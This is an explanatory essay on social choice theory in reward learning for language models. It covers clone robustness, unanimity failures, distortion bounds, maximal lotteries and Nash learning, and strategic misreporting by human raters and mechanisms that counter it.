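In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones as a requirement on voting rules. Language models make clones hard to avoid, because they tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The way the developer samples and filters responses determines how many versions of each answer reach the raters. Exact copies are easy to delete, but deciding which near-copies count as the same answer is much harder.

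Procaccia and colleagues adapt the requirement to reward learning with a measure of distance between responses. This could be the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts. Suppose the developer adds a new response y′ that is very close to an existing response y. A method is robust to approximate clones if two things hold:

- y and y′ receive nearly the same score.
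- The scores of all the existing responses, including y, barely change.

More precisely, for every tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that adding any response y′ within ε of y changes the existing scores by at most δ, and the scores of y and y′ differ by at most δ.

They prove that the standard fit doesn't meet this definition. The medicine example shows how it fails when C is again a refusal and we add paraphrases of A. Suppose raters choose at random between versions of A and compare every pair equally often.

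| Paraphrases of A added | Score of B (A = 0) | Score of C (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.85 |
| 3 | −0.07 | −0.77 |

Each paraphrase of A reduces the refusal's share of the pool, and B's lead depends on that share. With three paraphrases, A ranks first. The gap between B and C also shrinks from 1.55 to 0.70, even though neither was paraphrased. Making the paraphrases more similar to A wouldn't change these figures, which already assume that raters can't tell them apart.

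As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting responses by how distinctive they are. A response's weight is the probability that it is the nearest response in the dataset to a random point in the space of possible responses. The developer multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses, and each response's penalty by its own weight. A paraphrase of A mostly takes weight from A, so the versions of A together weigh about as much as A did alone. If A, B and C start with a third of the weight each, the scores stay at about 0, 0.31 and −1.24 no matter how many close paraphrases the developer adds.

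Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. They also tried both methods on responses to a single prompt, using language models as raters and neural networks as reward models. Adding clones changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. The experiment is only a small check of the theory because it used one prompt and simulated raters.

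The proof assumes that raters' choice probabilities change gradually with distance, so that two nearly identical responses split raters almost evenly. The first example, in which C was a clumsy paraphrase of B, violates this assumption because all hundred raters prefer B's wording. Weighting doesn't fix that case. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B's weighted Borda score is 57.5% and A's is 55%. If raters instead chose at random between B and its paraphrase, even the standard fit would keep A ahead by the original 60 to 40. So weighting works when raters are indifferent between clones, but a small preference that everyone shares can still decide the winner.

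The weights also depend on the chosen distance. The weighted fit still follows Borda's rule, but each response counts in proportion to the region around it. In the medicine example, B ranks first if the refusal's region takes up more than a fifth of the space, and A ranks first if it takes up less. Two reasonable embeddings could put the region's share on opposite sides of one fifth, and raters' answers can't show which embedding is right. If the distance is based on wording, "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may also count as clones. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method removes the need to find duplicates but requires specifying when two responses count as close.

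Switching from scores to maximal lotteries solves only part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-duplicates can, no matter how similar they are.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every rater ranks y above z, each rater also ranks y above every response that z beats, so y has the higher Borda score. Fitting a separate, unconstrained score to each response therefore respects unanimous preferences. Real reward models instead calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score also changes the scores of others.

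An earlier section showed how this can reverse a unanimous preference when a model can only use length and everybody prefers a medium-length response. That model was too simple to represent any rater's ranking. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the problem can arise even when the model can represent every rater's ranking. In their setting, the model scores each response by a weighted sum of its numerical features. Each rater also ranks responses by some weighted sum of those features, and the developer sees every rater's complete ranking.

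Here is a version of their counterexample with two features, detail and warmth. Sixty percent of raters value both equally, while the other 40% care only about detail and want as little of it as possible. We start with three responses.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank these responses in opposite orders. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of zero. K, L and M then have evenly spaced scores, which are also the best fit when each response's score can be set independently.

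We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies of K and L have very slightly less detail than the originals. The copy of M has 0.001 less detail and 0.002 more warmth. Every rater prefers this copy to M, because the larger group values the added warmth more than the lost detail, and the smaller group prefers less detail. But adding the copies hardly changes the fitted weights, so the model still gives detail a positive weight and warmth almost none. It therefore scores the copy below M.

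Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limited budget for the weights. In their simplest example, which has one rater, the squares of the weights on warmth and detail must add up to 1. Suppose the rater values warmth twice as much as detail. Response S has one unit of detail, T has neither feature, and U has 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more warmth than T. The rater ranks them S, U, T.

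Two of the three comparisons, S against T and S against U, are almost entirely about detail, and the differences are large. In the third, U against T, the difference is so small that the model predicts about 50% whatever the weights are. Putting nearly all the weight on detail gives a total loss of about 1.32. To rank U above T, the model must give warmth at least as much weight as detail, which raises the loss to about 1.49, so the best fit gets this comparison wrong.

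Disagreement among raters limits the weights without any explicit rule. If some raters prefer K to L and others prefer L to K, a large score gap in either direction makes some of their answers very improbable, which increases the loss. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the gaps moderate and places them where they reduce it most, which tends to be on comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. So a unanimous preference between two similar responses has little influence.

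Complete agreement among hundreds of raters is rare, but Halpern and colleagues argue that a rule that violates unanimity ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a case where agreement is more likely. If a developer compares responses on a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, we can treat each principle as a voter. When one response is better on all three, a reward model that violates unanimity may still prefer the other, which is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

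### Changing the rule

Ge and colleagues first tried fitting to majority preferences instead of individual ones. This guarantees pairwise majority consistency, which means that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the model can represent it, the fit will produce that ranking. But they also prove that any rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes violates unanimity. When the majorities form a ranking that no weighted sum of features can represent, the rule has to override at least one of them. Since the rule ignores the size of each majority, it may override a preference that everyone shares.

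Their solution, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, handles unanimous preferences separately:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins.
2. Rule out every set of feature weights that reverses a unanimous preference.
3. Among the responses that the remaining weights can put first, choose the one with the most majority wins.
4. Fill second place in the same way while keeping the first place fixed, and continue down the ranking.

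Step 2 always leaves at least one set of weights, because each rater's own weights are consistent with everything that all raters agree on. In the medicine example, the rule ranks the responses A, B, C if the features allow that order, whereas standard reward learning would put B first.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if more than half of the raters do, and a winning response still wins if a rater moves it up. A computer can find the ranking by solving small linear programs, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses.

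The rule is harder to use on real data. It doesn't need complete rankings, but the developer must know which response in each pair the majority prefers and whether that preference is unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, but a single mistaken click breaks unanimity. If each of 100 raters has a 1% chance of clicking on the wrong response, they will all agree on a truly unanimous pair only 37% of the time. Many sets of weights can also produce the same ranking of the sampled responses but rank new responses differently, and the rule doesn't determine which set to use.

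It also violates separability, which requires that if a rule gives two groups of raters the same ranking, it must give the merged group that ranking too. Kemeny's rule has this property and keeps it when restricted to rankings the model can represent, but the restricted version can violate unanimity. Adding unanimity as a constraint makes it lose separability. Ge and colleagues present their results as a framework for comparing methods and don't claim that their rule would train better models.

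### Larger models and better-balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that no fixed amount of flexibility in the reward model avoids the unanimity problem on every dataset. A model with enough freedom to give every response in a particular dataset its own score would avoid the problem there. But for polynomial reward models of any given degree, they construct a dataset with two features and three raters in which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. The construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have suitable limits. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

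These proofs show that a bad dataset exists for each model size, but not that such datasets are common, and the counterexamples use carefully placed responses. Reward models also have far more parameters than the models in these examples, but developers train them on very many responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy then ask whether developers can prevent the failure by choosing which responses to compare. They return to weighted sums of features and treat each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in feature space. Suppose the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. If at least two raters have different priorities, the best fit respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses that never appeared in the data.

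The proof uses symmetry. When the data are balanced in this way and the overall size of the weights is fixed, each rater's part of the loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the rater's. Suppose the model reverses a unanimous preference. Turning its weights towards the direction everyone prefers would reduce the angle to every rater's weights, and so reduce every part of the loss. The original weights therefore can't have been the best fit.

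Both conditions matter. The Bradley-Terry fit can violate unanimity when the feature differences vary in length, even if their directions are perfectly balanced. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Balancing the directions is harder, and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem also assumes a continuous spread of directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many real comparisons would approximate that spread closely enough.

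Balanced data don't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that requirement is desirable here. Suppose two groups of raters have different priorities. Pairwise majority consistency would force the model to adopt the larger group's weights completely, and to switch to the other group's as soon as the balance passed 50%. In many applications, a developer might prefer weights between the two.

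## How much welfare can be recovered from comparisons

A comparison records which response a rater prefers, but not how strongly. In the medicine example, sixty of the hundred raters rank the responses in the order A (no warning), B (warning), C (refusal), and forty rank them B, C, A. The first section gave two sets of utilities that both fit these rankings. In one, the sixty hardly mind the warning, valuing B at 0.9 and A at 1. Welfare, the average utility over the raters, is then 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. In the other, the sixty hate the warning and value B at 0.1, while the forty hardly care which response they get and value each at 0.9 or more. Welfare is then 0.96 for A and 0.46 for B.

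Someone who sees only the rankings can't tell which set is true. Choosing A gives up more than a third of the achievable welfare in the first case, and choosing B gives up about half of it in the second.

### Measuring the loss

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, credit Procaccia and Rosenschein with a measure of this loss called distortion. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio of the best option's welfare to the welfare of the option the rule picks, across all sets of utilities that could have produced the votes. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

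We can work this out for the medicine example if we assume everyone's best option is worth 1 and their worst 0, which rules out the second set of utilities. A does worst when the sixty like B almost as much. B's welfare is then nearly 1 and A's is 0.6, a ratio of 1.67. B does worst when the sixty value it at almost nothing, which gives A a welfare of 0.6 and B 0.4, a ratio of 1.5. A lottery that picks B 55% of the time and A otherwise has a worst-case ratio of only 1.22, because the utilities that are worst for one response favor the other.

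The classical results for the worst case over all profiles are discouraging. They usually assume that each rater's utilities add up to 1. If a rule picks whichever of m options has the most first places, at least 1/m of the raters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its welfare is at least 1/m². No option's welfare can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m². No rule that always picks a single winner can guarantee a distortion that grows more slowly than m².

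Borda's rule puts no limit on how much of the achievable welfare can be lost. Suppose three equal groups each have a different favourite and everyone ranks a fourth option second. The fourth option wins under Borda's rule and beats each of the others two to one in head-to-head comparisons, but its welfare is zero if people value only their favourites.

So the classical theory ranks counting first places, which is vulnerable to spoilers, above methods that most voting theorists think are better. Its guarantees also weaken as options are added. With m options, even the best lottery can lose a factor of order √m in welfare, so the guarantee is weak for a language model, which has practically unlimited possible responses.

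### What mistakes reveal

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtained much better guarantees by assuming that raters make mistakes. In their model each rater has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model. The chance that the rater chooses y over z is

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))),

where σ is the logistic function and u is the rater's utility. The number η, which they write as β, describes how reliably people choose what they value more. If η is 1, a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 only 73% of the time. If η is 4.6, they do so 99% of the time, and as η grows further the mistakes disappear.

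Mistakes are useful here because people make more of them when they care less. Suppose η is 4.6 and the sixty hardly mind the warning. They choose A over B only 61% of the time, while the forty choose B 99% of the time, so B wins 63% of all comparisons. If the sixty hate the warning and the forty hardly care, A wins about 75% of comparisons. Two populations with the same true rankings now produce different data, and in both cases most comparisons favor the response with higher welfare.

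This relies on the strong assumption that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate when the gap in utility is the same. Doubling one rater's η changes their answers in exactly the same way as doubling all their utilities, so a careful rater with mild preferences can't be distinguished from a careless rater with strong ones. If the sixty always choose A, however little they care, the data again show a 60–40 split.

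### A limit that applies to every rule

Even if the assumption holds, comparisons understate strong preferences, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap between the responses grows. With η at 4.6, increasing the gap from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response by 11 percentage points, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance by less than one point.

Suppose 10% of raters value a niche response at 1 and every ordinary response at 0, while the other 90% value the niche response at 0 and every ordinary response at about 0.048. When the niche response is compared with an ordinary one, the small group chooses it 99% of the time and the large group 45% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons. Ordinary responses also split evenly against each other, so the win rates don't distinguish the niche response from the rest. But its welfare (average value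 across raters) is 0.10, about 2.3 times the 0.043 of an ordinary response. If there are hundreds of ordinary responses, a rule has almost no chance of finding the niche one from these comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that if each rater answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is about η/2 when η is large. This holds however many raters there are. The limit rises with η, so more careful raters make the guarantee worse. When people make fewer mistakes, there is less in the data to show how much they care.

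### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a random choice of response that no other random choice beats by majority on average. We can find one by solving a zero-sum game in which two players each name a response. The first player's gain, which is also the second player's loss, is the share of raters who prefer the first player's response minus the share who prefer the second's. A maximal lottery is a strategy for this game that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

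In the three-way cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, the game is rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of one third for each win. Suppose the lottery picks the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent who always plays C, it wins with B and loses with A, so b must be at least a. Against one who always plays A, c must be at least b, and against one who always plays B, a must be at least c. All three probabilities must therefore be equal.

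The game also shows why a maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner, which is A in the medicine example. If the lottery gave B or C any probability q, an opponent who always played A would gain 0.2q on average.

Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries reach the limit in the last section exactly, and the proof is short. Consider how σ(ηd) − ½ grows as the utility gap d goes from 0 to 1. The curve stays below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of η/4, and above the straight line to its endpoint, which has a slope of s = σ(η) − ½. It follows that for any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

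σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · u − s · v.

Let u be a rater's utility for a response drawn from the maximal lottery and v their utility for the best response. Averaging over all raters and draws turns the left side into the lottery's win rate against the best response, minus a half. This can't be negative, because a maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any response. So s times the best welfare is at most η/4 times the lottery's welfare, and the ratio of the best welfare to the lottery's is at most η/(4s), which is the limit above.

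Ordinary reward learning without a drift penalty puts all its probability on the Borda winner. The proof for Borda's rule needs this inequality twice, because the rule guarantees only that the winner does well against an average response, not against the best one. Gölz and colleagues therefore get an upper bound equal to the square of the limit, which is of order η², and show that the true distortion is at least about η when η is large. Alipour and Goyal lower this upper bound to twice the limit when raters give full rankings under the Plackett-Luce model and every pair is weighted equally.

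| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Maximal lotteries | Borda, Gölz and colleagues' bound | Borda, Alipour and Goyal's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 | 2.75 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 | 6.92 |

The newer bound improves on the older one only when raters are more than about 98% reliable on this measure. For noisier raters, the older bound is tighter, and Borda's rule can't be much worse than the best possible method.

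Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which reward learning follows when developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair. By this measure, majority labels have no clear advantage or disadvantage. Counting first places does much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with η until the number of options limits it. Adding mistakes to the model therefore reverses the classical ranking of these two rules. Alipour and Goyal also show that, for large η, any deterministic rule that uses only the rounded sizes of majorities has a distortion of at least about 5η/8, compared with η/2 for maximal lotteries, which can randomize.

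### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and co-authors applied the same game to whole language models in a method called Nash learning from human feedback. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the developer uses a model that takes two responses to a prompt and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, rather than converting comparisons into scores. Two language models then each write a response to the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the predicted share of people who would prefer its response. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing how it writes.

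In practice, one language model trains against responses from versions of itself, which is called self-play. The game also penalizes both players for diverging from the starting model, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. For one prompt with a short list of responses and no penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which a standard linear program can find.

Unlike a reward model, the preference model can represent a cycle, because its predictions don't have to agree with a single ranking. If A, B and C were the only responses in the three-way example, the trained model would then give each one equally often.

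### What the drift penalty does to reward learning

Reward learning so far looks only moderately worse than Nash learning, but the gap can become much larger when the developer limits how far the language model may move from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. The same holds for DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

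The table shows a version of their example with η = 4.6. Nearly everyone has the same favourite response. A tolerable response is worth a little to most people, and a niche response is worth a lot to 4% of people.

| Response | Value to the 96% | Value to the 4% | Welfare | Win rate against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |
| Tolerable | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
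| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

Suppose the favourite appears in the comparison pool 200 times as often as each of the others. The fitted scores then depend almost entirely on how the other responses do against it, so the niche response scores higher than the tolerable one. Yet 70% of raters would choose the tolerable response over the niche one in a direct comparison.

This mistake is harmless if the language model can learn to write the favourite. But if the starting model almost never writes it and the limit on drift prevents that from changing, the model can only shift probability between the other two responses. RLHF shifts it to the niche one, which has a fifth of the welfare. In a similar example with η at 10 and a suitably lopsided pool, RLHF loses a factor of 500 in welfare. Nash learning avoids the problem because it compares the responses that the language model can reach. Its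 guarantee of about η/2 holds for any starting model and any limit on drift, relative to the best model within that limit.

Gölz and colleagues show that if the two responses in each comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion is unbounded for every value of η.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, is more favorable to RLHF. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model writes. They study a version of RLHF that clips the scores to a fixed range. When the two distributions of responses match, its distortion is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. When they differ, the distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to η × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of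 how many times more common any response is in one distribution than in the other. Because of the logarithm, a moderate mismatch increases distortion fairly little. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences.

The practical lesson for developers is to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train. Reusing a public dataset of other models' responses is cheaper, but it creates the kind of mismatch that the bad examples depend on.

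### How to read a worst-case ratio

Gölz and colleagues illustrate their result with raters who choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time. This gives η = 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning, which they call "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". Average utility is then at least 43% of what was achievable, whatever people's utilities are. The guarantee still allows a loss of more than half of the achievable welfare, which would be a poor result, but the examples that cause such losses need a carefully balanced population.

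The ratio also doesn't show which method will do better on a particular dataset. If the hundred raters never make mistakes and the sixty hardly mind the warning, Borda's rule picks B, with a welfare of 0.94, while the maximal lottery picks A, with 0.60. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee weakens as η grows and disappears when nobody makes mistakes. If the sixty hate the warning instead, the maximal lottery makes the better choice.

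Another weakness is that the ratio depends on what counts as zero. Welfare of 0.94 against 0.60 is a ratio of 1.57. If we add 1 to everybody's utilities, the ratio falls to 1.21 but their choices stay the same, so comparisons can't show where zero belongs. The model also gives a harmful response a utility of at least zero, although many people would say that some responses are worse than no response.

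Finally, distortion concerns average utility, so a model could achieve the best possible average and still give a minority nothing. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient.

I would use these results mainly to rule methods out. A guarantee of 2.34 is little help in predicting how well Nash learning will work, but an exponential loss is a good reason to check where the comparison data came from.

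### Knowing who is asking

The limits above apply when everyone gets the same lottery. A chatbot that has information about its users can do better, at least where a response mostly affects the person who asked. If it could identify which of the hundred raters was asking, it could give A to the sixty and B to the forty. Everyone would get their favourite, so welfare would be 1 under either set of utilities, and the developer wouldn't need to know how strongly anyone feels.

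If groups don't overlap, the developer can run Nash learning once for each group. But real users belong to several groups, and ten overlapping groups can produce over a thousand combinations, each with very little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that handles overlapping groups, still with only one comparison per user. As the data grow, every group gets the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, measured against the best single lottery for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

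The number of groups has little effect on how much data the algorithm needs, but if a group is half the size, the algorithm needs about twice as many users overall. Comparing a response that the current model is likely to give with a random alternative also works better than choosing both at random. With six responses, this reduces the bound on the number of comparisons by a factor of three.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and used held-out ratings to measure welfare. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with theirs. These losses are small, but there were only four options, and simulated comparisons can't show whether people's real mistakes depend on how much they care.

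### Asking each rater a second question

Some designers care about how evenly welfare is spread. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, favours the first response because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

One comparison per rater isn't enough for this kind of aim. An even split between two responses could mean that all the raters are indifferent, or that they form two camps with strong and opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and co-authors proved a version of this impossibility for raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for raters who never make mistakes.

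In Ge and colleagues' model, each response has numerical features and each rater has a weight for every feature. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. We can draw each rater as an arrow of length 1 that points towards what they want. In one population, the arrows point evenly in all directions. In another, half the raters want more detail and more warmth in equal measure, and the other half want less of both. Every comparison splits both populations 50–50, because for each rater there is another who wants the exact opposite.

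Asking each rater two questions distinguishes these populations: whether they prefer a more detailed response, and whether they prefer a warmer one. In the evenly spread population, 25% of raters give each of the four combinations of answers. In the divided population, half say yes to both questions and half say no to both. A response with one extra unit of both features has an average utility of zero in both populations, but the standard deviation of its utility is 1 in the evenly spread population and 1.41 in the divided one. A designer who subtracts a penalty for spread in utility, one of the objectives Ge and colleagues study, would therefore score the response lower in the divided population.

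More surprisingly, they prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of raters, not just its spread. With two features, such as detail and warmth, one can ask whether a rater prefers a more detailed response, then whether they prefer one that is less detailed but warmer by a much smaller amount. Only raters who care almost entirely about warmth say yes to both, so the share who do shows how common such raters are. Similar pairs of questions can measure how common every other weighting of the two features is. A single question is also enough if raters can say that they *strongly* prefer one response.

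### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare. This appears to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who prove that with one comparison per rater, the average welfare achieved can be lower than the best possible by a factor of η/2.

The difference arises because the arrows all have the same length. Suppose we ask each rater about a random direction and record that direction if they say yes and its opposite if they say no. The average of these records points the same way as the average of the raters' arrows, which is all we need to maximise welfare. But a rater with an arrow twice as long would give the same answers. The method therefore relies on the assumption that everyone cares equally overall, so a rater who is nearly indifferent about one feature must care about another. The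 niche example violates this assumption because 10% care a great deal and 90% care very little about anything.

So neither theorem shows that comparisons reveal how much one person cares relative to another. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences have the same total strength, and Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate for a given gap. They also allow the designer to ask about any direction in feature space, which requires a very large and varied set of prompts and responses.

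Asking each rater two questions also helps with the niche example. Suppose a rater compares one response with two ordinary ones and makes independent mistakes in the two comparisons. About 28% of raters choose the niche response both times, compared with 25% for an ordinary response, so a rule that looks at pairs of answers from the same person could identify the niche response. But Gölz and colleagues prove that, no matter how many comparisons each rater answers, their limit still applies to any rule that gives an option at most a 1/m chance of winning if it loses to every other option by majority. To do better on such examples, a rule must sometimes choose a response because a few people care about it intensely, even though it loses every majority contest, and whether that is fair is a question of values.

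### Other ways to learn more from raters

Paid raters already answer many questions, so developers who record which rater gave which answer could often get two answers per rater at no extra cost. But these theorems require a few answers from each of a very large number of people, and the typical dataset has many answers from a few dozen contractors. That is too few people to learn the distribution of preferences among millions of users, however many questions each one answers.

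Another method is to show people three responses and ask for the best. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and co-authors proved that this reveals essentially everything about a population, under certain assumptions about its structure. The earlier bus example shows why a third option helps. Pairwise choices alone couldn't reveal whether commuters see the red and blue buses as identical.

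Response times might help too, and the developer can record them without asking raters anything extra. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Echenique and co-authors, who infer how strongly a person prefers an option from how long they take to choose. If raters split evenly and answer quickly, they probably have strong opposing preferences, but if they hesitate, they may be close to indifferent. When raters compare language model responses, a slow choice can also mean that the responses were long, so the developer would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

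## Incentives to misreport preferences

In the medicine example, sixty raters rank the responses A (no warning), B (warning), C (refusal) and forty rank them B, C, A, so B beats A under Borda's rule by 140 points to 120. If the sixty report A, C, B instead, the totals become A 120, C 100 and B 80, and their favourite, A, wins. They still rank A truthfully, but they take points away from B by pretending to prefer a refusal to an answer with a warning.

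Each rater who tells this lie moves one point from B to C, so 21 liars are enough. More than 40 liars would be risky, because the other forty raters prefer C to A. If all sixty lied, the forty could counter by reporting C, B, A. C would then win with 140 points, and the sixty would get the response they like least. To lie well, a rater has to guess what everyone else will report.

The same lie can work on RLHF, because an idealised reward model ranks responses by Borda's rule. How much the sixty gain depends on how strongly the developer trains the language model towards high scores. With the weak drift penalty used earlier (β = 5), the model gives B 82% of the time and A 18% if the sixty report honestly. If they all lie, it gives their favourite, A, 76% of the time, but it also gives C, a refusal, 19% of the time and B 5%. If they value A at 1 and C at 0, they benefit from lying only when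 they value B at less than about 0.75.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that changing the voting rule can't remove this problem in general. Suppose a rule picks a single winner for every possible profile of strict rankings from a finite group of raters, and at least three options can win. If the rule is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can ever get a winner they prefer by reporting a false ranking, then it is a dictatorship, in which the winner is always one fixed rater's favourite among the options that can win.

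We can derive this from Arrow's theorem. Suppose a strategyproof rule picks x, but picks y if one rater changes their report. That rater's first report must have ranked x above y, and the second y above x. Otherwise a rater whose true ranking was one of these would gain by submitting the other.

We can now use the rule to build a group ranking of the options that can win. To order A and B, we move both to the top of every rater's ranking, keep each rater's order of the two, and see which one wins. The previous step shows that the winner must be A or B, and that rearranging the other options can't change which. The group's order of A and B therefore depends only on how each rater orders them, which is Arrow's independence condition. Similar arguments show that the group ranking is transitive and respects unanimity. Arrow's theorem then implies that the ranking has a dictator, whose favourite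 must also win under the original rule.

The theorem guarantees only that some rater can gain by misreporting under at least one profile of preferences. In the medicine example, no single rater can change the result, because B leads by 20 points and one person can close the gap by only one. The theorem also leaves open three ways to avoid the problem: restricting the preferences people can have, choosing at random, and using payments.

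### Medians and random dictators

Suppose five people choose how cautious a medical assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ideal settings are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If their preferences are single-peaked, the developer can ask for each person's ideal and use the median, which is 5. The person whose ideal is 7 would like more caution, but reporting 10 leaves the median at 5, and reporting a number below 5 lowers it. If the developer used the average instead, which is 5.4, the same person could raise it to 6 by reporting 10.

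Hervé Moulin generalised this rule in 1980 by letting the developer add fixed votes before seeing any reports, then take the median of the reports and fixed votes together. Four fixed votes at 10 would produce a setting of 9, the ideal of the most cautious person, while two at each end of the scale would leave the median at 5. Both versions are strategyproof, and neither produces a setting that everyone would want to move in the same direction.

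Unlike a median, a random dictatorship doesn't need preferences that fit on a single line. The developer draws one rater at random and adopts that person's favourite, so A would win 60% of the time and B 40%. A rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn, in which case naming their true favourite is best for them. But a compromise can't win unless it is somebody's favourite. For example, if three equal groups each value a different favourite at 1, the other groups' favourites at 0 and a fourth option at 0.9, the lottery gives an average welfare of one third, while the fourth option would give 0.9.

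### Payments

Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In Stanford's example, the bids are 2, 6, 4 and 1, so the person who bid 6 wins and pays 4. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, so nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to group decisions. It picks the option with the largest total reported value, then charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others. Suppose three hospital departments share a language model that can give long or short answers. Long answers are worth $50 more than short ones to cardiology, while short answers are worth $30 more to surgery and $10 more to radiology. The mechanism picks long answers because $50 exceeds the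 combined $40. Without cardiology, the other two would have had short answers, so cardiology pays the $40 they lose.

If surgery claims that short answers are worth $60 to it, they win by $70 to $50. But without surgery, long answers would have won by $50 to $10, so surgery pays the difference, $40, for something worth $30. In general, a participant's payoff is their value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported value for it, minus the best total the others could have had alone. The participant can't affect the last term, and an honest report makes the mechanism maximise the sum of the first two. (Stanford's chapter reverses the signs of the terms for the others' value, which would reward people for harming them.)

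The mechanism is vulnerable to collusion. If surgery and radiology both claim $60, short answers win $120 to $50. Short answers would still win if either department were absent, so both departments pay nothing. One participant with two accounts could do the same. The mechanism also measures preferences in money, so it gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more.

### Rewarding effort

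A developer who pays annotators often worries less about lies than about carelessness. A natural response is to pay for accuracy. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) defines a strictly proper scoring rule as one where people maximize their expected score only by stating their true beliefs. Such a rule is useful when someone can check the answers, but honest annotators may still put in little effort.

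The problem arises when students grade each other's work. Stanford reports that Jason Hartline and co-authors found a scoring rule under which a student could earn about 96% for accuracy by giving every submission 80%. To reproduce this number in a simple case, suppose true grades average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rule deducts the squared error from 1. Always answering 0.8 then earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 on average. A student who hasn't read the work can honestly give 0.8 as a best guess, and reading carefully would add at most four points to the average score.

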